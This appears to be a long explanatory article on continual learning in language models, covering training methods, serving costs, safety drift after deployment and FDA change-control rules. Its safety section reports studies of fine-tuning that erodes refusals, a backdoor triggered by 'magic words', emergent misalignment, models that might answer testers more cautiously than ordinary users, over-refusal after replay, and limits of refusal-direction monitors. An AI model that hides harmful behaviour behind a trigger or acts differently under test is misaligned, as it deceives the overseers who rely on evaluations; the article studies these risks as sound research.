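How much a model forgets also depends on who wrote the text it trains on. In ordinary fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce an expert's answer word for word. This changes its style and habits as well as its knowledge, even where its own wording would have been just as good. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) keeps the expert's example but has the model write the answers it trains on.

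Self-distillation fine-tuning uses the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's context contains a question and a worked example, while the student's contains only the question. The student writes an answer, and the program calculates which words the teacher would have been likely to produce at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Cursor's hints for Composer 2.5 work in a similar way.

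The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters. The score for older skills is the model's average on six tests of general knowledge, reasoning, programming and following instructions. It was 65.5% before the new training.

| New task | Accuracy before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After self-distillation | Older skills after ordinary fine-tuning | Older skills after self-distillation |
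|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1% | 66.2% | 70.2% | 53.4% | 64.5% |
| Choosing software tools | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 65.4% |
| Medical questions | 30.1% | 35.5% | 40.2% | 60.2% | 65.4% |

After self-distillation on chemistry, the average fell by only one point, but the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 66.8%. Ordinary fine-tuning cut that score to 35.3%. A developer who tested only chemistry would have missed the decline in following instructions with either method.

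The model also learnt about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 80% of questions fully correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 89% after self-distillation. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, fine-tuning scored 80% and self-distillation 98%. But the unchanged model did slightly better when given the right article for each question, scoring 91% on the first measure and 100% on indirect questions. Putting facts into the weights is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers cost, saves context space or avoids the difficulty of finding the right article.

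Self-distillation needs a model that can learn from an example in its context. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but scored four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long. The student sometimes copied phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, even though only the teacher had been given a text.

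If the teacher is the latest version of the student, small random changes feed back into the next round of training and grow until training breaks down. Shenfeld and colleagues instead made the teacher a running average of the student's recent weights, which changes more slowly. They have not shown that the method works with ordinary conversations, where users' corrections may be vague or wrong.

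### From play to lessons to weights

Ordinary use rarely produces expert examples, but it produces records of what the model did and what happened next. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, Microsoft Research, 2026) describes a method that turns these records into notes, then uses the notes to update the model's weights. The user's side only has to collect the records, and all the training happens on the provider's server.

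The researchers tested the method on two text games. In Frozen Lake, the player must cross a 3 × 3 grid without falling into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player must push a box onto a target in a 6 × 6 grid. They removed the rules from the instructions, so the model had to work them out from messages about illegal moves, walls and holes, without any numerical reward.

A round of learning has two stages. In the first, the model plays a set of games (15 for the smallest model, 25 or 50 for the others), then reads the records one by one, adding lessons that might help on other maps. The program repeats the process ten times with different random choices, producing ten collections of lessons.

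In the second stage, called on-policy context distillation, the model learns to play as if it still had the lessons in its context. The program collects more games and cuts each one off just before one of the model's moves. The student sees the unfinished game and writes its next reply. A frozen copy of the same model, the teacher, sees the unfinished game and one collection of lessons. Training minimises

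L(θ) = E[(1/|y|) Σₜ D(S(· | x, hₜ) ‖ T(· | e, x, hₜ))]

In this formula, x is the unfinished game, e the lessons, y the student's reply, |y| its length in tokens and hₜ the part of the reply before token t. S and T are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to each possible next token. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

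D(S ‖ T) = Σ S log(S/T)

Suppose the player stands directly above a hole. Without the lessons, the student gives "down" a probability of 80% and "right" 20%. The teacher, whose context includes the lesson that H marks a hole, gives "down" 10% and "right" 90%. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.9), or about 1.36. If training moves the student to 20% and 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.04. The student now usually avoids the hole without needing the lesson in its context.

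The provider then sends the updated model back to the user's side, where it plays new games, and the next round begins. The first round gave these results on maps that the models had not trained on:

| Game and model | No lessons | Lessons in context | Lessons in weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3% | 23.8% | 31.1% |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 18.2% | 21.4% |

The student did better than its teacher, even though the teacher had access to the lessons. Dong and colleagues explain that the second stage applies the lessons to many game positions that were not used to write them.

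The results depended on how the experience was written and which model it came from. When Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on raw game records instead of lessons, it won only 7.8% of Sokoban games, hardly more than before. Qwen3-1.7B reached 31.1% on Frozen Lake with lessons from its own games, but only 22.7% with lessons from the larger Qwen3-4B. If this holds more widely, a company that replaces its model may not be able to simply reuse the old model's lessons for the new one.

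Models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all improved again in a second round of Frozen Lake. By the third round, the smallest model's replies were about 30% shorter than at the start. Its ability to follow unrelated instructions stayed close to the original level, but declined when the researchers trained the model on the teacher's replies instead of its own.

The games gave clear, immediate feedback, which a chatbot's users seldom do, and no real users took part. Each round of training used at least 1,280 game samples. Someone who gave an assistant ten tasks a day would need about four months to supply that many, so a provider would probably have to pool many users' records. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026), which introduced the second stage, also applied it outside games, to lessons from mathematics problems, without showing the model the correct answers.

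The published Sokoban lessons contain mistakes about the game. One describes X as an obstacle, and in another, the player's aim is to reach O. X is actually the box, and O is its target. The researchers told the model to "reach the goal", which may have encouraged the error. Other advice in the lessons, such as checking each move for walls, was sound, and the model won more games overall. After the second stage, such mistakes may survive in the weights even if an operator corrects the notes.

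The new version of the model persists after a session. If the provider sent everyone the same update, users who supplied no games would get it too.

### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) let a model write some of its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of facts and conclusions that follow from the passage. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the passage and the list, and answers questions with neither in its context.

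A second loop teaches the model to write better lists. The model writes several lists for the same passage, and the program trains a separate copy of the model on each. The program then rewards the list whose copy answers the questions best, and the model learns to write more lists like it.

Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7% of the questions correctly before training on the passages. Training on a passage alone raised this to only 33.5%, and adding lists written by the original model raised it to 39.7%. Lists from GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3%, and lists Qwen wrote after two rounds of reinforcement learning raised it to 47.0%. When Qwen learnt 200 passages together, it scored 43.8% with these lists, which was still higher than its score with GPT-4.1's lists for the same 200 passages.

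In another test, a 1-billion-parameter model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles. The share of attempts that led to a correct answer rose from 20% before reinforcement learning to 72.5% after it. The researchers made the test easier by picking eight puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. Settings chosen by people solved all eight.

SEAL's weight changes are meant to last, but they interfere with each other. When Zweiger and colleagues taught the model one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, because the system had no protection against forgetting. Testing a single self-edit also took 30 to 45 seconds, since each test required training and questioning a whole model. A round of reinforcement learning with 50 passages and five edits for each would take two to three hours if the edits were tested one at a time.

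The model also controls only part of the process. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that modifies the system. In SEAL, a self-edit can only supply training data and settings for a fixed training procedure. People also provided the questions and correct answers that determined the reward. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it still has access to the passage.

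### Weights that change while the model reads

Test-time training uses the text a model is reading as training data. A standard language model looks back at every earlier token when it generates a new one, so each token takes longer as the text grows. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let the model look back only 8,000 tokens, and the model stores what it can of the older text in its weights.

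As the model reads, it predicts each next token and compares the prediction with the real one. After every 1,000 tokens, it updates its weights with a gradient step to reduce the errors, so a text of 128,000 tokens produces 128 updates. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each has a fixed layer beside it to preserve knowledge from pre-training.

An ordinary model gains little from such updates because its training did not prepare it to learn this way. Tandon and colleagues therefore include this kind of learning in training before release. The training program lets the model adapt to a sample text, measures its predictions along the way and adjusts the starting weights so that the next adaptation works better.

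The resulting model, with 3 billion parameters, predicted text slightly better than a standard one at every length up to 128,000 tokens, and processed text 2.7 times faster at that length. But it recalled exact details poorly, finding a passkey hidden in 128,000 tokens only 6% of the time, compared with 99% for the standard model. It may therefore absorb the style and subject of a novel well but be unsuitable for finding a clause in a contract.

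Tandon and colleagues reset the changed weights at the end of each document, so the changes are lost unless an operator saves the updated layers.

### Parts that learn at different speeds

Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) replaces the usual division between fast, temporary context and fixed weights with a range of update speeds. It describes a model as a set of nested learning problems, each with its own information and update frequency. One part might change every few words and another only after a long stretch of text. Its experimental model, Hope, combines a component that modifies itself with a memory whose parts update at different rates. The paper reports that Hope did better at continual learning and reasoning over long texts.

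*Nested Learning* also takes a less optimistic view of forgetting than Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who expected a large network to have room for a new task near its solution to the old one. It regards forgetting as a natural result of compressing experience into a network of limited size, which has to discard something to make room. The two-weight network illustrates both views. It had room for a new task that required w₁ + w₂ = 4, but if that task had required w₁ = 3, no training method could have satisfied both tasks. Slow parts can delay the loss of old knowledge, but they don't remove the limit on how much the network can hold.

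If parts of a model update at different speeds, the operator would still have to choose what persists after a session. It could keep a user's changes in the slow parts and reset the fast ones, or restore the whole model to its original state. It would also have to store any changes it kept.

### The cost of giving everyone their own weights

Even if forgetting is solved, the time it takes to read weights from memory is a serious obstacle to giving each user personal weights. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic for one user. Providers therefore batch many users' conversations so that the chip can read each weight once and apply it to all of them. This works only if the users share weights.

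A model with 8 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, needs 16 gigabytes of memory. If an adapter modified 128 of its tables (four in each of 32 layers), and each table had 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, each correction would contain 65,536 numbers with the thin tables described for LoRA. The whole adapter would have about 8.4 million numbers and take up 17 megabytes.

| | One shared model | Shared model with an adapter for each user | A separate model for each user |
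|---|---|---|---|
| Storage for 1,000 users | 16 GB | 33 GB | 16,000 GB |
| Weights to read for one token each for 50 users | 16 GB | 17 GB | 800 GB |

A full copy for every user would therefore need about 1,000 times as much storage and lose nearly all the benefit of batching. Adapters roughly double the storage and increase the amount of data read by about 5%. Real systems also need memory for conversations, and for gradients during training, but the difference is large enough that adapters are the likely compromise.

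Test-time training falls in between. A 760-million-parameter version of Tandon and colleagues' model changes 88 million weights in each session, which take up about 176 megabytes. A thousand simultaneous sessions would need 176 gigabytes for the changed weights, more than 100 times the size of the original model, though the server can free each session's memory when it ends.

A personal adapter also prevents bad training from affecting other users, but it can still cause forgetting, as the 71% drop in Lin and colleagues' test suggests. In experiments on small models that learnt from a series of personal tasks, some adaptations were harmful even though the scores on those tasks looked fine. A sensible precaution is to save a checkpoint after each round of training and compare its answers to a fixed set of unrelated questions with those of earlier checkpoints.

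Data is also scarce, because each conversation happens only once. A service can save each conversation in a buffer and train on it several times in the background while the agent keeps running behind an ordinary chat interface. In an early prototype, reusing old conversations was critical to learning from few examples. On a deliberately difficult task, the weight updates carried over to later situations better than in-context learning did, and the agent forgot less. However, saved conversations become outdated as the model changes, which is why Cursor insisted on fresh data for Composer.

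### What the main products do

Published evidence suggests that, as of December 2026, the main chatbots don't change their weights to learn from individual users. Their memory features rely on stored notes and past chats, and Anthropic keeps the weights behind each model identifier fixed. In January 2026 Shenfeld and colleagues wrote that AI systems "remain static after deployment", and in March Dong and colleagues said that models discard the experience they gain in use.

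A laboratory may still be trying it. Companies disclose little about internal tests, and a provider could attach small adapters to some accounts without users noticing any difference from stored notes.

OpenAI and Cursor have each pooled data from customers' use to train a model that many people share. A programmer who corrects Cursor's model, Composer, may slightly change the next version for every other customer, but details of her project will carry over only if they are stored outside the weights.

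## Safety tests of a model that changes after testing

When a developer updates a model from live use, its pre-release safety test results start to go out of date. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities, and writes secure code by default. These results hold until the next version if CodeBot's weights stay frozen, but if the weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions, then after six months people are using a different model from the one that was tested.

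CodeBot could drift in three ways, even if nobody attacks it. It could gain dangerous skills from security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for good reasons. It could refuse less often, because users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate and are happier when it complies. It could also learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions that testers ask, and answer them more cautiously than ordinary ones. Researchers have measured the loss of refusals many times, but there is much less evidence about new dangerous skills or extra caution during tests.

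### New skills from ordinary conversations

Further training can add specialist knowledge, as self-distillation did with chemistry. But the chemistry training relied on expert examples chosen for the purpose, whereas CodeBot would have to learn exploit techniques from scattered conversations.

Skills can also carry over between subjects. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, cites a finding that adding computer code to pre-training data improved models' reasoning in ordinary language. Tests for dangerous skills may therefore have to cover subjects that the updates never touched. Both examples come from planned training, so they suggest that everyday use could cause this kind of drift but don't show that it would.

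### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Safety training usually comes late in a model's development, so there is little later training to overwrite it. The online essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that continual learning removes it.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that further training can make a model less safe even when the training data is harmless. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a widely used collection of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the most harmful grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. In a deliberate attack, fine-tuning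 GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share from 1.8% to 88.8%.

How much new training weakens a model's safety varies greatly with what the model is taught. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave LLaMA2-7B safety training and then taught it a single new task. The model then fulfilled 66.0% of harmful requests if the task was solving mathematics problems, 46.4% if it was programming, and 6.2% if it was sorting film reviews into positive and negative. This may be because mathematics and programming teach a model to give full answers, while sorting reviews needs only a label. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) suggests that the weakening is a structural property of fine-tuning itself.

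Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem partly to the wording of refusals in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". They argue that a stock phrase like this is easy to learn and overwrite because it has little connection with the request or the rest of the model's language.

Researchers trained one copy of Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests with a fixed reply and another to explain what was wrong with each request. They then trained both copies on 7,473 mathematics problems. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 60.6% to 16.2% in the copy with the fixed reply. The drop was smaller in the copy that gave explanations, but its rate still fell by about half, from 67.7% to 34.2%.

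### Replay protects refusals at a price

A model in service would go through many updates. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two models on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They tried all six orders, with 5,000 examples for each task, and tested the models on 240 harmful requests.

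Without protection, both models ended up less safe in every order. On average, the share of harmful requests that Mistral-7B fulfilled rose from 52.1% to 68.7%, and Llama-3-8B's rose from 5.8% to 33.5%. Llama's final figure ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order, and was highest when the science questions came last.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then mixed 500 replay examples into each task, of which 350 were harmful requests and 150 were harmless requests that looked suspicious. They used the examples in two ways. In one, they trained the model on written replies that refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones. In the other, called distillation, they trained the model to keep its output probabilities close to those of the original model. The table gives averages for three of the six orders.

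| Training | Mistral: harmful requests fulfilled | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests fulfilled | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and written replies | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and distillation | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
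| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

With both kinds of replay, the models learnt the new tasks about as well as before and ended safer than they started. But Mistral then refused most of the harmless requests in a test designed to provoke mistaken refusals. Distillation kept each model close to its original behaviour, which is useful only if that behaviour was good. The row for training on tasks alone also shows a benefit of losing refusals, since Llama became much more willing to answer harmless questions.

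Alssum and colleagues also found that replay worked well. Replay with distillation cut the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled after mathematics training from 66.0% to 0.5%, while accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 24.8% to 22%. Elastic weight consolidation, which needs no old data, reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled to 44.8%.

So safety can survive further training, at least in small models that learn a few tasks. But these experiments used prepared data and did not test pressure from users, the cause that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes. The closest evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who trained a model on ratings from simulated users. The model learned to give harmful advice to the users who rewarded it.

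### Narrow training with broad effects

New training can also change a model's behaviour in areas that seem unrelated to the training data. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on code with security flaws and found that the models also gave harmful answers to general questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes models that praised dictators and recommended crimes after training on 6,000 examples of such code. It reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

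The intent behind the examples seems to matter. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. Examples from subjects other than code can also produce it. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three deliberately misaligned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports, on 168 questions outside those subjects. Between 26.8% and 34.5% of their answers were misaligned.

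This matters for CodeBot because users often accept insecure code without noticing the flaw. The source of the training text also matters. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found that human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but synthetic questions and answers based on the same pages did. A coding assistant that trains on its own accepted suggestions also learns from model-written answers.

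However, most code that users accept is presumably sound, while Betley and colleagues' training examples were all flawed. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a small amount of harmless training data, even on an unrelated subject, can reverse the misalignment. An occasional insecure login page is therefore unlikely to have the same effect as thousands of consecutive flawed examples.

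### Different behaviour under test

Qi and colleagues showed that a model can pass a safety test and still behave badly in use. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to give harmful answers to 100 harmful requests that contained three "magic words" and to refuse 100 requests without them. In the safety test, 4.2% of the model's replies got the most harmful grade, compared with 1.8% before fine-tuning. When the researchers added the magic words to the same requests, the share was 63.3%.

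The researchers deliberately trained their model to show this difference, whereas CodeBot would have to develop it through ordinary use. That could happen if conversations with testers entered its training data and it received better feedback for being cautious in them. More frequent testing would then make the problem worse by giving CodeBot more chances to learn what a test looks like. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest switching off learning during each test. This would stop the model from learning from the test, but it could still recognise tests from clues learned elsewhere.

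### How small losses could add up

Suppose each update preserves 99.9% of the refusals a model still has. After n updates, the share of the original refusals that remains is 0.999ⁿ, which is about 41% after 900 updates. A developer who released five updates a day would reach 900 in six months.

The experiments do not support the assumption that safety erodes at a constant rate. In one of Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's sequences, the share of harmful requests that Mistral fulfilled fell from 72.9% to 57.9% during the last task. When Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues varied the amount of later training from 1,000 to 10,000 examples, harmfulness changed little at first, then rose steeply and levelled off. Real updates also vary in size, and some may include replay. The calculation is useful mainly as a warning that a loss too small to notice in one update could matter after hundreds.

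### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in refusals from 99% to 98%. The test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and should detect a real fall of this size 80% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, a standard approximation for the number of prompts per version is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

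The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and 80% targets. With p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.98, the result is about 2,300 prompts per version. Like the erosion calculation, this is an illustration, and it assumes that the prompts are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

Research tests are often much smaller. Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful prompts, and *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) used 420. By the same formula, 420 prompts per version are enough to detect a fall from 99% to about 96%, but not a fall to 98%. Tests of this size are adequate for a study of large effects but not for a developer looking for slow drift.

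Testing both versions of the model on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. In the best case, where the update removes some refusals and adds none, about 800 prompts are enough to detect a fall in the refusal rate from 99% to 98%.

Which earlier version a developer compares against matters even more. If each update preserves 99.9% of refusals, the first one lowers the refusal rate from 99% to 98.9%. Detecting that change would take more than 160,000 prompts per version, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the decline. Comparing with the version that originally passed the safety tests works better, because after ten updates the rate would have fallen to about 98%, a drop that a test with 2,300 prompts would usually detect.

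Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A developer who tests five updates a day with a 5% false-alarm rate would get about 90 false alarms a year from this one test. A stricter threshold would reduce them but would require more prompts.

### Testing each checkpoint before release

A developer can avoid much of the problem by keeping learning and release separate. Cursor did this with Composer, testing each new checkpoint before release even on a five-hour cycle. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's argument applies most strongly to models whose updated weights go into use without testing. The Initiative acknowledges that continual learning at scale has not yet reached the most advanced models.

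Testing checkpoints works less well for rare harms. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 100,000 requests, a test with 2,300 typical requests has about a 2% chance of including one. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 requests. At the same rate, a service that handled ten million requests a day would produce about 100 dangerous answers in that time. Testers can improve their odds by concentrating on risky requests, but they have to know which ones are risky. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update before release and still missed the flattery because it had no test for it.

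Testing is even harder when each user has personal weights. If a million users each had an adapter that changed every day, testing each new version with 2,300 prompts would take 2.3 billion prompts a day. A provider could test a random sample of adapters to estimate their average safety, but this could easily miss a few users whose models had become harmful, much as average scores hid the targeted manipulation in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

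Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that testing after every step, as in traditional online learning, works for a system with a few well-defined tasks but not for a general-purpose assistant that learns separately from each user.

### Drift limits, logs and separate parts

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how much a model may change from the version that passed its tests, and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model learns in use. If the model began refusing fewer requests after a particular batch of conversations, the logs would help engineers find that batch, and they could then restore an earlier checkpoint. However, someone must first notice the change, and restoring a checkpoint also discards anything useful the model has learned since.

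Another proposal is to keep safety behaviour in a fixed part of the model and let only a separate part learn. Adapters are a simple version of this. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained their models with adapters, as did Alssum and colleagues, and refusals still fell. The model's reply depends on both parts, so the part that learns can override the fixed one.

Alssum and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts an adapter's changes to keep them in line with the model's earlier safety training. They made a tenth of the training data harmful. With SafeLoRA, the model fulfilled 24.4% of harmful requests after training on mathematics and 72.4% after training on film reviews. With replay and distillation combined, it fulfilled 2.3% and 5.9%, respectively.

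### Monitoring the model's internal features

Behavioural tests can cover only a small fraction of possible requests. If engineers knew which internal features produced refusals, they could instead check those features after every update. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares this to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected to the wheels. These checks might reveal damage before the model's behaviour changed, but the tools for tracking how features change during training are not yet mature.

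Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested one candidate, the refusal direction. To find it, they recorded the numbers inside one layer of the model while it processed harmful and harmless prompts, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Arditi and colleagues had previously found that removing this direction from a model nearly eliminated its refusals.

The amount the direction changed was a poor guide to safety. In Mistral, its similarity to the original direction, where 1 means unchanged, was 0.737 after training on the tasks alone and 0.718 after training that included written replies, yet the first model fulfilled 69.6% of harmful requests and the second 1.0%. A drift limit of 0.9 would still have triggered a retest of both. In Llama, training on the tasks alone left the similarity at 0.891 while harmful compliance rose from 5.8% to 38.3%, so a slightly looser limit would have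 missed a serious decline in safety.

The mechanism behind a behaviour can also change while the behaviour stays the same. In the original Llama model, removing the refusal direction eliminated 69% of refusals. After training with written replies, removing the retrained model's own refusal direction eliminated only 6%. The model still refused, but its refusals barely depended on the direction that the engineers were checking.

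Checking whether the model still recognises harmful requests may not help either. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of three versions of Llama-3-8B, including one without safety training. The classifiers told harmful prompts from harmless ones with about 99.7% accuracy in every version, although some versions refused far more often than others. The two kinds of prompt came from different datasets, so the classifiers may have relied partly on differences in style.

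Results for emergent misalignment are more encouraging. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* identifies a "toxic persona" feature that sometimes revealed a problem before tests of the model's answers did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that blocking a small set of internal directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. This is promising for a known problem in one model, but a monitor for one kind of misalignment could miss another.

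### Forecasting where a model is heading

If nobody can test every version, developers could try to predict which ones will go wrong. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose putting many copies of a system through long simulated histories, with ordinary users in some and attackers in others. Testers would periodically pause learning, measure each copy's skills and tendencies, and then resume it. They could use the records to train a monitor to predict, from a system's current state and expected inputs, how its behaviour will change.

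Such forecasts could fail for two reasons. Small differences between two systems might grow rapidly, as they do in weather forecasting, making predictions useful only for a short time. A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations might never reach a harmful one that a real user or attacker could trigger. One example is enough to show that either problem exists, but simulations cannot rule it out, however many are run without incident.

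Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers may be able to design systems that avoid these problems. A developer could choose an update rule that makes copies with slightly different histories more alike over time. The developer could also stop a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where forecasts are reliable, and pause or reverse learning if the monitor could no longer track the system. Each of these measures would limit how much an assistant could adapt to its user.

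## Rules for products that keep learning: medical devices and the EU AI Act

An official approval, like a safety test, applies only to the version that was examined. US medical device law and the European Union's AI Act deal with this in similar ways. Before it starts selling a product, a company describes the changes it expects to make, and changes that match the description don't need a new approval. This works much better for planned retraining than for an assistant that learns whatever its users teach it.

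### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most moderate- and high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. Most AI devices go through the 510(k) route, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. In this route, the company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval instead, and new kinds of lower-risk devices can use a third route, called De Novo.

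A later change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. The consultancy Innolitics calculates that AI devices took an average of 150 days to get clearance in 2025. A company that retrained its model every month would therefore have about five submissions pending at any time.

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs § 360e–4*, which Congress added in December 2022, lets the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The company can then make changes consistent with the plan without another submission. The device must be safe and effective without the changes, so a company can't get a weak product authorised by promising to improve it later. If another company wants to use the device as a predicate, it must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

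The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the current guidance for AI devices, recommends that a plan have three parts. The December 2024 edition explains them in detail.

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes, such as retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or serving a group of patients for whom there was too little data before. It states how often updates will happen, whether software or people will put them into effect, and whether every device will get the same update. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.
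- The modification protocol explains how the company will collect and separate its data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. It compares each modified version with the original device.

The company runs the tests itself and keeps the records, and the FDA does not intend to review the adequacy of these changes again. But if the company departs from its plan, the device generally becomes legally "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can have it seized or ask a court to stop its sale.

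### Updating a lung diagnosis device

Fibresolve is software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs, without invasive procedures. The FDA authorised the software and its change plan through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update made under that plan and uses older names for the plan's first two parts.

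The pre-specifications, which correspond to the description of modifications, defined the kinds of change the company could make. The change protocol covered data management, retraining, performance tests and the release of updates. The developers retrained the model and tested it on data from patients who were not in the training data. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease whom it identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom it clears). The developers also checked that it was not meaningfully worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. They could then release it without a new submission.

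The fixed targets protect overall accuracy no matter how many updates follow. But the check on patient groups compares each update with the previous version, so it could miss a slow decline that a comparison with the original device might reveal.

The FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, uses a hypothetical example to show the limits of a plan. An imaging system highlights possible cancers after the patient receives an imaging drug. Its plan allows retraining to speed up detection, provided that sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer makes processing 20% faster with equivalent accuracy, so it can release the update under the plan. It then wants to use the system with a different dose of the drug. The plan doesn't include this change, which could significantly affect safety, so the manufacturer needs a new submission.

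### Few plans and mostly locked models

By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices. Most of the recent ones have no change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counts 28 plans among 168 devices from 2024 (17%). Innolitics counts 30 among 295 in 2025 (10%). Its *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026) counts 12 records that referred to a plan, out of 86 in the second quarter of 2026 (14%). The counts may use somewhat different methods, but they don't suggest that plans are quickly becoming more common.

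A device with a plan does not necessarily learn by itself. Fibresolve is locked, so it stays the same until its developers release a new version. *Key Takeaways from the AI Trends in Medical Devices Panel* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, states that all of the more than 1,000 AI devices authorised by then used locked algorithms. *AEGIS* more cautiously describes marketed devices as "generally locked". Few authorised AI devices, if any, therefore appear to change their own models without somebody releasing each update.

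The FDA will consider plans for medical devices that include "continuous learning", in which software puts changes into effect automatically. Its guidance advises manufacturers to set limits on how far these automatic updates may go.

Testing is a major obstacle, especially if a device learns separately at each hospital. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate the sensitivity of its own version to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence. If the true figure is about 90%, the hospital needs

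n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384

patients who have the disease. A hospital with 50 such patients a year would need almost eight years to collect them, and by then the device would have changed again. A manufacturer that releases one version to 100 similar hospitals could collect that many cases in about a month.

### Learning systems under the AI Act

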